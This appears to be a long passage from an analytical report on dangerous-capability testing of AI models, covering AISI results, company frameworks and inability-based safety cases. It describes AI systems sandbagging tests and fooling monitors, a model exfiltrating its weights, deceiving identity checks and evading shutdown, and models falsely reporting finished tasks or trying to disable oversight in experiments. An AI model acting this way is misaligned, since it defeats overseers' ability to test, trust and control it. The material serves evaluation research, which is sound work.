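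Google DeepMind was already using a game in 2023 that comes closer to testing deception. In "Make-me-say", a model has to steer a human who doesn't know the goal into saying a particular word. A model that plays well can conceal a purpose for one conversation. Deceiving an overseer for months would also require the model to stay consistent across many conversations, some of which it might not remember.

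### Political strategy

Shevlane and colleagues describe political strategy as the social modelling and planning needed to gain and use political influence in situations with many actors and a rich social context. A model with this skill might advise a would-be dictator on which generals to promote and in what order, or plan how to gain influence itself.

The persuasion experiments do not measure this, since each involved one persuader, one listener and one topic. AISI's report on AI trends, which has data up to the third quarter of 2025, includes a survey of nearly 2,500 UK voters. In the week before the 2024 general election, 32 per cent of the chatbot users among them had used a chatbot to research the election. AISI then ran an experiment comparing chatbots with ordinary internet searches, and found that both improved people's knowledge of political issues by almost the same amount. This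 is reassuring about misinformation, but it does not show whether a model could plan a coup.

Shevlane and colleagues proposed testing models with forecasting competitions on world affairs or political negotiations. A high score would be evidence of social modelling, because it is hard to predict how a negotiation will end without some understanding of what each side wants. It would be weaker evidence of planning, because the questions are about events that the forecaster does not influence. A good forecaster can predict that a coalition will collapse without knowing how to bring it down. A better test might put a model into a long simulated negotiation with several parties, although the results would depend on how realistic the other parties were.

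### Weapons acquisition

The weapons entry covers gaining access to existing weapons systems, making discoveries that lead to new ones, building a biological weapon with human help, and giving someone instructions for building one. A user who obtained such a weapon could cause extreme harm directly.

AISI studied whether models help people without scientific training to plan dangerous laboratory work. Participants wrote a protocol (step-by-step instructions) for recovering a virus. Those who used leading AI models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol as a group that had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are not the same as probabilities. If 20 per cent of the internet group had succeeded, for example, their odds would be 1 to 4, and multiplying those odds by 4.7 would give the AI group a success rate of about 54 per cent.

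AISI scored protocols from 1 to 10, with anything under 5 missing an essential component, and checked the feasibility of selected protocols in a laboratory. But someone with a feasible protocol can still fail to produce a virus, for example by contaminating a sample or misreading an instrument. Models can help with these problems too. On written questions about experiments that had gone wrong, human experts in biology scored 44 per cent, and the best models scored almost 90 per cent higher than the experts. Every leading model that AISI tested scored higher than the experts, so the human comparison no longer separates strong models from weaker ones. AISI also reported that novices with access to a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. The link between use and success is hard to interpret, because more determined novices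 may simply have asked more questions.

The models could find the genetic sequences for a *plasmid*, a small ring of DNA that biologists use as a tool, but still struggled to put them together in the right order. These results all concern biology and chemistry, so they provide no evidence about whether a model could gain control of existing weapons, which would depend more on its skill at hacking and deception.

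### Long-horizon planning

Long-horizon planning means making and carrying out plans with many interdependent steps, adapting them when something goes wrong, and doing so in unfamiliar settings without much trial and error. It is not harmful in itself, and a model needs it for ordinary tasks such as organising a conference. It matters for extreme risk because it lets a model combine separate skills to carry out a larger project.

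A small gain in reliability can make a long plan much more likely to succeed. If a plan has $n$ steps, each of which succeeds with probability $p$, and a single failure ends the attempt, the whole plan succeeds with probability $p^n$. With 32 steps, each step must succeed about 96.3 per cent of the time for a model to finish three times in ten, and about 98.4 per cent of the time for it to finish six times in ten. This suggests why a modest improvement between two versions of a model might double the number of completed attacks. It is not an estimate of how reliable Mythos Preview was, because the steps of a real attack differ in difficulty and a model can often retry one.

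The usual measurement is a *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a given probability. AISI calculates one for cybersecurity at 80 per cent reliability. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 it was 16 minutes, which means that the model would succeed four times out of five at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. If the horizon doubles every $d$ months, then after $t$ months it has grown from $H_0$ to

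$$H(t) = H_0 \cdot 2^{t/d}.$$

In November 2025 AISI estimated the doubling time $d$ at 8 months, which means horizons would grow a little under threefold in a year. In February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth in a year. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's data on software tasks. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than expected from the cybersecurity trend.

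By then AISI was running out of sufficiently difficult tasks. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. To calculate a horizon, AISI had to limit each model to 2.5 million *tokens* (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) per task, compared with the 100 million it allowed on the cyber ranges. Without the limit, success rates were too high for the calculation to work. Shevlane and colleagues had recommended that tests cover a wide range of difficulty so that researchers could watch a capability approach a danger threshold. AISI's tests no longer made this possible for the strongest models.

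A time horizon is also only a rough match for the 2023 entry. A task can take a person ten hours because it is complicated or because it is tedious, and a model might easily complete the tedious one without planning. The entry requires a model to plan across many domains and adapt to adversaries, whereas AISI's tasks are all in cybersecurity and few involve an opponent who reacts.

### AI development

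The AI development entry covers building new AI systems from scratch, adapting existing ones to perform better on dangerous tasks, and making human developers significantly more productive. This capability can strengthen all the others, because a model that is good at AI research could help build a successor better at hacking or biology.

At the end of November 2026, AISI's leaders warned the British prime minister in a published letter that using AI to develop AI could speed up progress considerably in 2027. The business magazine Inc. Russia reported the letter's main figures. In August, Anthropic's Claude models did most of the work, under human supervision, in 26 per cent of the company's research tasks, up from under 1 per cent in February. At OpenAI, the average researcher was managing AI agents that did the equivalent of almost six eight-hour working days of work each day, up from about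 half a day at the start of the year.

AISI was worried about both a loop in which each system builds a stronger one and the partial automation of AI research. If models write more code and run more experiments than people can check, a company has to let other AI systems do some of the checking. Mistakes they miss could then affect the next generation of models. This could happen even if no system can do AI research alone. Anthropic had not found any AI system developing new models fully autonomously.

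These numbers are probably the best available guide to how quickly the work is changing, but they measure use rather than capability. A capability test gives every model the same task under the same conditions. Claude's share of the research also depends on how willing staff are to delegate, and it could rise because managers encouraged them to. Six days' worth of agent activity may produce less than six days' worth of progress if much of it is wrong or unnecessary. Much of the data also comes from the developers' internal assessments. Even so, an increase from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent in six months is hard to explain only by staff becoming more willing to delegate.

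### Situational awareness and self-proliferation

A situationally aware model knows that it is a model and has some idea of which company trained it, where its servers are and who has administrative access to them. It can also distinguish between training, testing and real use, which allows it to behave differently in each.

AISI looked for one possible consequence, *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test. When told to sandbag, models could do worse on dangerous tasks while doing as well as before on harmless ones, and could be subtle enough to fool automated monitors. To check for sandbagging without instructions, AISI used a monitor to search more than 2,700 transcripts of its past tests. It found no model that wrote about intending to underperform, but in a few cases models noticed that they were being tested and acted differently.

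The search was useful, but it could miss a model that recognised a test without mentioning it, or one that sandbagged without explaining itself in writing. It also covered only a small part of the entry. A direct measurement of situational awareness would mix real and staged situations and count how often the model told them apart.

Self-proliferation includes escape as well as the autonomous replication that ARC Evals tested for. In the 2023 paper's description, a model might break out of its environment by exploiting a vulnerability or suborning an engineer, then pay for its computers with freelance work or ransomware. The danger is that the people responsible for the model could no longer switch it off.

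AISI's *RepliBench* introduced 20 tests of whether a model can replicate itself. One requires the model to copy its weights to another server past security measures, and another to open an account with a cloud-computing provider. On 11 of the tests, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time. The 2026 cybersecurity results suggest that newer models would do considerably better.

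Some of the scores are based on a lenient standard. In the first round of testing, the best of seven models had a better than even chance of at least one success in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 kinds of task. A model that succeeds with probability $p$ on each independent attempt has a $1-(1-p)^{10}$ chance of at least one success in ten, which passes 50 per cent when $p$ is about 7 per cent. This standard is sensible when a model can fail unnoticed and try again, but it is misleading if the first failure gets the model caught.

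These tests are particularly hard to make realistic. Shevlane and colleagues noted that a badly managed test of self-proliferation could lead to actual proliferation. AISI therefore ran its tests in isolated environments and, where possible, with simulated banks and cloud providers. These precautions make the tests safer but make it harder to know how a model would fare against real companies.

### Combinations

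Shevlane and colleagues expected the most dangerous scenarios to combine several of the nine capabilities, and left later research to work out which combinations matter most. For example, AISI's *RepliBench* divides autonomous replication into four abilities: getting hold of the model's own weights, obtaining money or computing power, installing working copies on new machines, and keeping those copies running without humans regaining control.

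A model trying to leave its developer's servers needs situational awareness to find its weights and hacking skill to get them out. A cloud provider or bank may then ask for proof of identity, so the model needs to deceive someone. It also needs enough engineering skill to run itself on unfamiliar hardware, and enough foresight to set up a replacement before somebody shuts the first machine down. The attempt fails if the model is good at hacking but cannot pay for a server, or good at deception but cannot reach its weights.

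If the four abilities succeed independently with probabilities $p_1$ to $p_4$, then

$$P(\text{replication}) = p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4.$$

A model that succeeds 75 per cent of the time at each of the four required abilities has about a 32 per cent chance of replicating. Another model that always succeeds at three of them and never at the fourth has the same average score but no chance of replicating. An overall score like the 60 per cent from summer 2025 therefore doesn't show how close a model is to replicating. The weakest ability matters more, and in those tests the models were weakest at the later stages, installing copies on new machines and keeping control of them.

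A model's weak points can disappear suddenly. In the first round, every model failed a test that required a selfie and a matching fake identity document to fool a simple identity check. AISI thought this would keep models out of ordinary banking unless a human helped, but it expected scores to rise substantially with the next models because image generation had improved since the tests. An accomplice with a bank account would remove the obstacle immediately, even if the model didn't improve.

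AISI cautioned that a model that can't do all the component tasks for the four abilities probably can't replicate by itself, but one that can do them all may still fail to put them together. The cyber results support this caution, since Mythos Preview solved most expert-level challenges but at first completed the 32-step range in only three of ten attempts. Testing capabilities one at a time is therefore a reasonable way to find out that a model lacks something essential, but it doesn't give a good picture of what the model could do by combining them.

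### Skills that matter most against overseers

Shevlane and colleagues describe all nine entries as things a model can do. The deception entry covers the skills a model would need to deceive, many of which a novelist or a fraud investigator also has. Yet deception, situational awareness and self-proliferation seem out of place in a list of capabilities, because it is hard to explain why they are dangerous without imagining a model that would use them against the people in charge of it.

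In the formula $C \land (U \lor M)$, skill with weapons is dangerous through misuse ($U$) alone. Situational awareness adds to the risk almost entirely through misalignment ($M$), because a terrorist gains very little from a model that knows where its own servers are. Deception and self-proliferation can add to the risk through either route. A fraudster would pay for a model that lies well, and a criminal might deliberately release one that copies itself.

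Situational awareness raises $C$. It also makes deceptive alignment possible, which makes it harder to establish that $M$ is false. This is a reason to measure situational awareness even if the model seems well behaved. A high score should make a tester less confident in that good behaviour, though it doesn't show that the behaviour is fake.

Tests of these capabilities can accidentally measure disposition too. During *RepliBench*, some models refused to continue after identifying the environment as a simulation, others skipped parts of a task that seemed ethically dubious, and some reported finishing tasks they hadn't started. All of these behaviours lower a model's score for self-proliferation, although the score should fall only when the model is unable to do the task. The two sandbagging studies separated capability from propensity more cleanly. AISI tested whether a model could underperform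 by instructing it to, and looked for a propensity by searching old transcripts for sandbagging that nobody had asked for.

AISI cited experiments in which models had tried to disable oversight or copy themselves to reach a goal. It suggested that models might not do this outside the laboratory more because they lack the ability than because they lack the motive. If so, progress in self-proliferation would remove the main protection against replication. The argument depends on how well contrived experiments predict behaviour in ordinary use.

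### Later lists

Testers soon adapted the nine entries. *Gemini* (2023), Google's technical report on its first Gemini models, cites the paper for its concept of dangerous capabilities. Google combined persuasion and deception into one category and tested both in one-to-one conversations with human participants. It narrowed weapons acquisition to information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. For chemistry, it asked more than 360 factual questions with fixed answers. These are far easier to mark than a plan for making a weapon, but answering them is also much further from causing harm.

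AISI's trends report groups capabilities by how they might lead to harm. Biology, chemistry and hacking capabilities could help people misuse AI, while self-replication and sandbagging could lead to people losing control of it. A third group covers effects on society and includes persuasion. The first two groups are close to the 2023 distinction between offensive capabilities and those that help a model evade oversight.

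| 2023 entry | A later counterpart | Reason for testing or concern |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber-offence | AISI kept it | Helps attackers, and also defenders |
| Deception | *Gemini* merged it with persuasion | Could enable large-scale harm |
| Persuasion and manipulation | AISI kept persuasion, as an effect on society | Influence on political opinion and misinformation |
| Political strategy | AISI studied voters' use of chatbots, a different question | Effects on what voters know |
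| Weapons acquisition | *Gemini* narrowed it to questions about four kinds of weapon risk | Could enable large-scale harm |
| Long-horizon planning | AISI measured task length within cybersecurity | Tracks how much models can do alone |
| AI development | Inc. Russia reported AISI's warning about automated research | Faster progress and less human checking |
| Situational awareness | AISI studied sandbagging, one possible result of it | Could hide dangerous capabilities from testers |
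| Self-proliferation | *Gemini* kept it, and AISI called it self-replication | Could help a model to evade human control |

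## 2023 to 2024: how tests of capability alone became a safety argument

If a model can't do something dangerous, whether it would try may not matter. Between September 2023 and the end of 2024, several AI companies built their safety policies largely on this idea, and researchers worked out what a developer must assume for it to hold.

### Why capability puts a ceiling on risk

Let $H$ be the event that a model causes a particular extreme harm, through either misuse or misalignment. Let $C$ be the event that the model has the capability that the harm requires. If the harm can't happen without the capability, then

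$$P(H) = P(C)\,P(H \mid C) \le P(C),$$

because $P(H \mid C)$, the probability of the harm given the capability, is at most 1. A developer who is 99.9 per cent sure that a model can't help anyone make a biological weapon can therefore put the risk that it does so at 0.1 per cent or less. The developer doesn't need to know how many users want a weapon, how reliably the model refuses them, or whether it has aims of its own. All of these affect $P(H \mid C)$, and the bound holds even if $P(H \mid C)$ is 1.

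Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, used a longer version of the equation for *scheming*, in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals that its developer did not intend:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{can scheme}) \times P(\text{will scheme} \mid \text{can scheme}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{will scheme}).$$

The middle factor is a propensity. Balesni and colleagues included it, but they thought the science of alignment was too immature for developers to make it a core part of a safety argument. A developer who agrees can set it to 1. If all three factors were 10 per cent, the true risk would be 0.1 per cent, but this developer could claim only that it was no more than 1 per cent. Leaving out propensity would overstate the risk tenfold in this case, which is safer than understating it.

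Developers understandably liked this approach. A finding that a model lacks a dangerous capability covers a terrorist who misuses the model, a model that pursues its own ends, and a thief who steals the weights and removes the refusals, though the finding may no longer hold if someone trains the model further. The approach also avoids measuring propensity, which is harder.

The bound is only as low as the tester's uncertainty, however. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a new model has some dangerous capability. The developer's test detects the capability in 90 per cent of the models that have it and wrongly reports it in 5 per cent of those that don't. If the test finds nothing, the chance that the model has the capability anyway is

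$$P(C \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{0.2 \times 0.1}{0.2 \times 0.1 + 0.8 \times 0.95} \approx 2.6\%.$$

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) gave 0.1 per cent as an example of an acceptable probability that a deployed system causes a catastrophe. For $P(C)$ to be that low in this example, the test could miss only about 0.4 per cent of capable models. It is hard to see how anyone could have established such a low miss rate with hardly any capable models to try the test on.

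The developer could instead accept the 2.6 per cent and argue that even a capable model would cause a catastrophe less than 4 per cent of the time. But that argument would be about users, safeguards and propensity, and testing capability was attractive because it seemed to make such an argument unnecessary.

### The first company frameworks

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 19 September, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. ASL-1 is for models that obviously pose no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2. Models at this level show early signs of dangerous capabilities, but the help they offer is either available elsewhere or too unreliable to raise the risk much. A model reaches ASL-3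 if it would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it succeeds at half of a set of tasks related to replicating and surviving on its own.

Anthropic's threshold covered anything a model could do after fine-tuning, better tools or other extra work costing less than 1 per cent of its total training cost. Somebody could almost certainly fine-tune away a model's trained refusals on that budget, so refusals did not affect the model's level. Anthropic deliberately excluded propensity from the classification in this way. It also warned its testers not to mistake a refusal for inability.

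Anthropic could not test continuously during training, so it designed its tests to trigger early. It committed to testing at least every three months and after every fourfold increase in *effective compute*, a measure of the computing power used in training that also accounts for better methods. It aimed for a sixfold buffer between the point where a test triggers and the point where a model becomes dangerous. Suppose the tests trigger at effective compute $E$ and danger begins at $6E$. A model that falls just short of triggering them at one check will have reached about $4E$ by the next, and danger begins at 1.5 times that level.

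The arithmetic is sound, but it assumes that effective compute predicts the capability and that someone knows roughly where the danger begins. The same policy stated that nobody could yet put a true upper bound on what a generative model can do.

If tests found that a model was below the ASL-3 threshold, Anthropic could continue training it and release it without the stronger ASL-3 safeguards. The company still had to apply the ASL-2 safeguards, which included training the model to refuse harmful requests, automatically detecting harmful prompts, and securing the weights against opportunistic attackers.

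Anthropic committed to pausing training if a model reached the threshold, and to resuming only once it had the stronger security measures in place. Before release, world-class experts would also have to try and fail to get seriously dangerous help from the model with its refusals and the company's misuse detection switched on. Refusals could therefore affect the release decision but not the model's classification. This is close to the heuristic that Shevlane and colleagues proposed four months earlier.

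The policy also defined catastrophe narrowly, as large-scale devastation that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. It explicitly excluded broader social processes in which AI plays an indirect part, so it did not cover gradual disempowerment. This narrow definition makes it more plausible that a catastrophe requires one of the listed capabilities, though accidents caused by incompetent models remain an exception.

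OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed in December. It rated models as low, medium, high or critical in four categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and autonomy. In the weapons category, a model rated medium gives meaningful help to people who are already experts. A model rated high lets someone with basic training, such as an introductory biology course, create a known threat, and one rated critical lets anyone do so.

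OpenAI planned to score each model before and after *mitigations*, the measures it takes to reduce risk. For the first score, it would test versions of the model without safeguards, fine-tuned for a particular kind of misuse. It could release a model only if the score after mitigations was medium or lower, and continue developing it only if that score was high or lower.

A model that scored medium without mitigations could therefore go on sale because of its inability alone. A model that scored high needed mitigations, and OpenAI's examples worked in different ways. Removing dangerous material from the training data lowers a model's capability, training it to refuse changes its propensity, and restricting access to trusted customers changes who can misuse it. Because all three could lower the same score, the score after mitigations measured overall risk and could not show which condition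 had changed.

Under its framework, OpenAI required direct evidence about alignment only for models that were critical before mitigations. The evidence had to show dependably that such a model would not start critical-risk tasks without explicit instructions. A model was critical in autonomy if it could copy itself off the company's servers or do AI research without any human help. High autonomy already included work that would be a significant step towards self-improvement, but at that level OpenAI required no evidence about what the model was inclined to do.

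In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, was glad the framework existed but thought that its "critical" thresholds, and its "high" threshold for autonomy, seemed too high. This matters for the bounding inference because, if a threshold is above the point where serious harm becomes possible, a model can be below it and still have the capability that the harm requires. More accurate tests would not help, because they would only confirm that the model was below a threshold that was set too high.

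Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a basic plan shared by all the frameworks then available, which were these three and one from a smaller company, Magic. The developer identifies dangerous capabilities, explains how it will measure them, sets thresholds above which a model needs additional mitigations, and outlines what those mitigations might be. A model below a threshold does not need the additional mitigations for that capability. The plan has no threshold for propensity, so a developer could follow it without finding out how a model below the capability thresholds tends to behave.

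### From a policy to a safety case

A company can truthfully report that a model is below its thresholds without having shown that such models are safe. To show that, it needs a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. Regulators and companies use safety cases for nuclear power stations, aircraft and offshore oil platforms. Reviewers assume that the system is unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise.

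Safety cases spread after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led people to question the older approach of checking designs against a list of rules. Buhl and colleagues thought safety cases suited AI because nobody yet knew which rules would keep an AI system safe. They also reported the objection that safety cases can give a false sense of security, since a good one is hard to write and review. There is little evidence either way about how well safety cases work.

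No company had published a full safety case for a leading model, but the argument existed in a looser form. Buhl and colleagues noted that companies were arguably already using *system cards*, their reports on new models and test results, to claim that models were safe because they weren't capable enough to do serious damage.

### The inability argument

Clymer and colleagues sorted arguments that AI systems are safe into four kinds, which they illustrated with a robber and a diamond. The diamond may be safe because the robber is a baby (*inability*), because the robber is in jail (*control*), because the robber doesn't steal (*trustworthiness*), or because a trustworthy head of security has vouched for the arrangements (*deference*). A developer who makes an inability argument claims that a system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even on unmonitored servers with plenty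 of computing power.

The argument has six premises:

1. A *red team*, meaning a group of experts who play the part of attackers, has identified strategies by which users or the AI system could cause the harm if nothing restricted the system.
2. The team has designed *proxy tasks* such that a system that can't do the tasks can't carry out the strategies.
3. The system can't do the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning on them.
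4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the system has at these tasks.
5. The system will remain unable to do the tasks for as long as it is deployed, even if it learns or somebody modifies it.
6. The red team is good enough at finding harmful strategies, compared with the system and the people who will use it.

If $S_1, \dots, S_n$ are the strategies and $T_i$ is the proxy task for strategy $S_i$, the reasoning is

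$$H \Rightarrow (S_1 \lor \dots \lor S_n), \qquad S_i \Rightarrow T_i, \qquad \lnot T_i \text{ for every } i, \qquad \text{therefore } \lnot H.$$

This is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. There is usually a premise to reject.

The first arrow holds only if the list of strategies is complete. Clymer and colleagues conceded that red teams will inevitably miss some, so they asked only for a team that compares well with likely attackers. They also recommended that regulators read the developer's safety case alongside a "risk case", in which outside experts argue that the system is dangerous. Haddon-Cave had proposed a similar change after studying the crash of a British military aircraft, the Nimrod. A risk case seems a sensible precaution, because the developer's tests don't cover strategies that nobody thought of.

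The second arrow, from strategy to proxy task, is also hard to establish. Clymer and colleagues considered one strategy in which an AI system survives on the internet and makes money. Their example of a proxy task was opening an account with Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. But a model that couldn't open the account might still make money another way, such as by stealing cryptocurrency. Failure at a proxy task is strong evidence that a model can't carry out the strategy only if every version of the strategy requires the skill that the task tests.

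To test whether the model can do the tasks, members of the red team can do them first and then fine-tune the model on a record of what they did. If the model still fails, that is decent evidence that it can't do them. But the model might have been able to succeed with a method that the humans didn't demonstrate, the demonstrations might have been too few or too similar, or the training might have gone badly. A sufficiently advanced model might also hide its ability, or even resist the training. Clymer and colleagues wrote that researchers did not yet understand well when this kind of fine-tuning works.

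The premise about the future weakens one of the argument's main attractions, which is that a stolen model would be harmless. A model can become more capable after its tests, because users often find better *scaffolding*, the software that lets a model use tools and work through many steps. A developer can watch for such improvements, but it can withdraw the model in time only if it still controls the weights, so it needs good security.

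Alternatively, a developer can look for a *margin of safety* by checking that the model also fails easier versions of the dangerous task. If a model can't exploit a simple flaw when someone tells it where to look, a somewhat better prompt or tool probably won't enable it to attack a bank. This is probably the best defence of the inability argument, because a wide margin allows for modest errors in several of its premises at once. Few people would dispute Clymer and colleagues' view that GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, was unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

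When the margin is thin, small doubts about the premises add up quickly. If a developer is 95 per cent confident in each of the six premises, and errors in them are independent, the chance that all six are true is $0.95^6$, or about 74 per cent. The remaining 26 per cent is the chance that the argument fails to show that the model is safe. It is not the chance of catastrophe, since a model can be harmless even if the argument for its safety is bad. To be 99.9 per cent confident in the whole argument, the developer would have to be about 99.98 per cent confident in each premise.

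### The trustworthiness argument

A trustworthiness argument is that a system reliably won't cause a catastrophe even though it could. Clymer and colleagues gave this argument a simpler structure with three claims: evaluators have reliably tested the system's behaviour in a wide variety of circumstances; that behaviour has always had some property, such as following the developer's rules, that would prevent a catastrophe; and the system will continue to behave that way for as long as it is deployed.

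This can go wrong in two obvious ways. Conditions in use may differ from those in the tests, for example because millions of users together try harder to get around the system's refusals than the testers did. The system may also encounter an input that makes it misbehave catastrophically but is so rare that it never came up in testing. Clymer and colleagues thought developers would probably need fundamental research advances to deal with these problems in advanced systems.

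Arguments from inability and arguments from trustworthiness both have to support a claim about a practically endless range of possibilities with a finite number of tests. A developer who argues for inability has to show that no prompt, tool or training would let the model succeed, and one who argues for trustworthiness has to show that no situation would make the model misbehave.

Capability is still easier to test than propensity. Dangerous tasks usually have easier versions, so testers can often see a capability developing, whereas a rare and disastrous lapse may have no milder form that appears first. Testers can also learn something about what a model was able to do by fine-tuning it to succeed at a task, but fine-tuning it to misbehave changes the propensity they are trying to measure.

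Clymer and colleagues rated capability tests as strong evidence of safety, and thought developers could largely collect this evidence with existing methods. They expected developers to rely first on inability, then control, then trustworthiness as systems became more powerful.

### How far developers relied on inability

In October 2024, Buhl and colleagues wrote that early safety cases for AI would probably rely on inability arguments. In November, Balesni and colleagues wrote that developers were "relying primarily on inability arguments" to suggest that current systems could not cause catastrophic harm. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues made much the same observation that month in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, adding that the arguments could be implicit or explicit.

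The three papers share several authors, so they are not independent reports, and none of them surveyed companies' decisions systematically. But OpenAI later gave a similar account of its own practice in the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*. According to the framework, OpenAI had until then been confident that its models were safe to deploy in the areas it tracked because their capabilities were limited. Its evaluations had indicated that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, weren't capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity.

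### A worked example: the risk of cyberattacks

Goemans and colleagues turned the inability argument into a template that a developer could fill in for hacking. They chose hacking because experts understand relatively well how attackers cause damage. The template starts with a broad claim and breaks it into narrower ones until each is specific enough to check against evidence. At each step it lists the assumptions behind the breakdown and the *defeaters*, or reasons a claim might fail despite the evidence for it.

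The top claim is that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk if deployed. Goemans and colleagues did not define "unacceptable" with a number, because they thought nobody could yet reliably connect test scores to a probability of harm. The template's claims are therefore either true or false, and it can't give a value for $P(C)$, even though the bounding inference is about probabilities. They suggested that researchers might later assign probabilities to the claims and calculate how confident to be in the conclusion.

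The template first divides attacks into conventional and novel ones. Testers can list and try conventional attacks, but they can't test a model on an attack nobody has imagined. For novel attacks, the developer therefore promises to monitor how people use the model, revise the safety case if something new turns up, and withdraw the model in an emergency.

This part of the case depends on what the developer does after release, so it is not really an inability argument. It fails if an attack does its damage before anyone can respond, or if the developer is reluctant to withdraw a profitable product. It is weakest for a model whose weights are public, since the developer can't take back the copies.

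A risk model describes a conventional threat by naming an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, the attacker is a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst who knows little about security. This person has up to $1,000 and several weeks to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure, such as a water supply. The claim is that the AI model can't raise the attacker to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", someone with one to three years of professional experience.

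Developers need to test at least the easiest risk models, on the assumption that an AI model that can't help with basic attacks is unlikely to be a serious concern for harder ones. This assumption seems less safe for AI systems than for people, who generally learn the basics first. AI systems' strengths and weaknesses often differ from ours, so a model might fail at something simple and still be useful for one difficult step in a sophisticated attack. Goemans and colleagues listed a different reason the argument could fail, which is that governments may keep some attack methods secret. They suggested that developers work with national cybersecurity authorities to reduce this problem.

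The proxy tasks are two sets of capture-the-flag challenges, one for finding weaknesses and one for exploiting them, which a computer can mark easily. The developer has to assume that success at the challenges predicts success against real infrastructure, and that the threshold score corresponds to a real difference in skill. To set the threshold, researchers would ideally test how well non-experts and apprentices do at the challenges without access to the model. But volunteers may be less determined than real attackers, and a developer in a hurry to release a product has an incentive to choose tasks that its model does badly.

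The threshold also misses some improvements that matter. Suppose non-experts solve 10 per cent of the challenges by themselves and apprentices solve 30 per cent. If non-experts solve 18 per cent with the model's help, they are still well below the apprentices, so the model passes as safe even though it has nearly doubled their success rate. That could matter a lot if non-experts far outnumber apprentices. Goemans and colleagues recognised a related gap and called for research on how AI might make attacks larger or more frequent.

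**The evaluation setting** determines who or what attempts the challenges. In a *human uplift study*, volunteers attempt them using the model as a chatbot. In an automated evaluation, the model works as an agent, sometimes with hints from a supervisor. An attacker with some technical skill might build an agent that is better at hacking than the attacker would be with a chatbot, so a developer that ran only the human study could miss this risk. The template relies on experts to confirm the assumption that the chosen settings cover the realistic ways of using the model.

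**The result** is a specific, checkable claim, for example that the model scored no higher than the apprentice baseline at finding weaknesses. It supports the top claim only if the developer ran the test correctly and brought out as much of the model's ability as the attacker in the risk model could. A data analyst with $1,000 won't use the most advanced methods, so moderate elicitation may be enough. For a hostile state, testers should use the best available prompts, tools and fine-tuning, and keep going until further work makes little difference.

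Even then, a state might train the model on a private collection of software flaws, and hackers may not publish the tricks they discover. A developer can compensate by setting the threshold conservatively. The model might also underperform on purpose, though Goemans and colleagues thought this very unlikely for models at the time and less relevant to misuse.

The template assumes without evidence that some of its lists are complete, for example that poor elicitation and deliberate underperformance are the only important reasons a test might understate what a model can do. Such assumptions may be unavoidable, and it is better to state them than to hide them. Goemans and colleagues thought that coping with this kind of uncertainty might be the central challenge for AI safety cases.

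The template also covers only misuse. It doesn't address a model that attacks a network of its own accord, which Goemans and colleagues considered speculative at the time. An inability argument can in principle cover both misuse and misalignment, because a model that can't break into a power station can't do so on a user's behalf or on its own initiative. But the tests have to suit each threat. A model that raises a data analyst's score only slightly, because the analyst doesn't know what to ask for, might do much better when it works alone with good tools. A developer worried about misalignment would need other risk models, and therefore other proxy tasks and thresholds.

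### When a model passes the tests

A model that can do the proxy tasks isn't necessarily dangerous. The argument relies on the strategy requiring the task, $S_i \Rightarrow T_i$, and the reverse doesn't follow. A model might solve capture-the-flag challenges and still fail against a real network with people defending it. Once a model can do the task, $\lnot T_i$ is false, so the argument gives no reason to believe the model is either safe or unsafe.

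The developer can respond by looking for a harder proxy task, as Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed. If a model triggered a test, the company would pause training and analyse the risk, and if it decided that the test had been too cautious, it could write new ones and continue. This is sometimes right, since Anthropic designed its tests to trigger early. But the company deciding whether the test was too cautious also wants to continue training, and a developer could keep replacing tests until a model was dangerous.

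Harder tests can only postpone the point at which inability arguments fail. Clymer and colleagues gave these arguments their lowest rating for how well they would work on very capable systems. They reasoned that a system able to automate half of all cognitive work, measured by economic value, would probably also be able to make a profit and replicate on the internet. AI companies want to sell systems that are good at programming, research and planning, and these skills are also useful for hacking and for making weapons. If the companies succeed, they will probably no longer be able to argue that their systems can't do serious harm.

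The developer then has to argue that $P(H \mid C)$ is low because of control measures, the model's propensities, or both. Buhl and colleagues pointed out that neither kind of argument yet had well-established methods, and that developers would come to depend on these arguments just as more dangerous capabilities increased the potential harm. By April 2025, OpenAI expected its systems to soon be capable of creating a meaningful risk of severe harm, and wrote that it would need reliable safeguards.

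## 2023 to 2026: whether capability can be measured without assuming that the model tries

One of the six premises of the inability argument is that a model can't do certain test tasks. But a student who hands in a blank exam gets zero whether they knew nothing or decided not to answer. If AI models can also fail in both ways, a tester who concludes that a model lacks a capability is assuming something about what the model was trying to do. The result of a capability test would then depend partly on propensity, contrary to separability.

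### What it is for a model to have a capability

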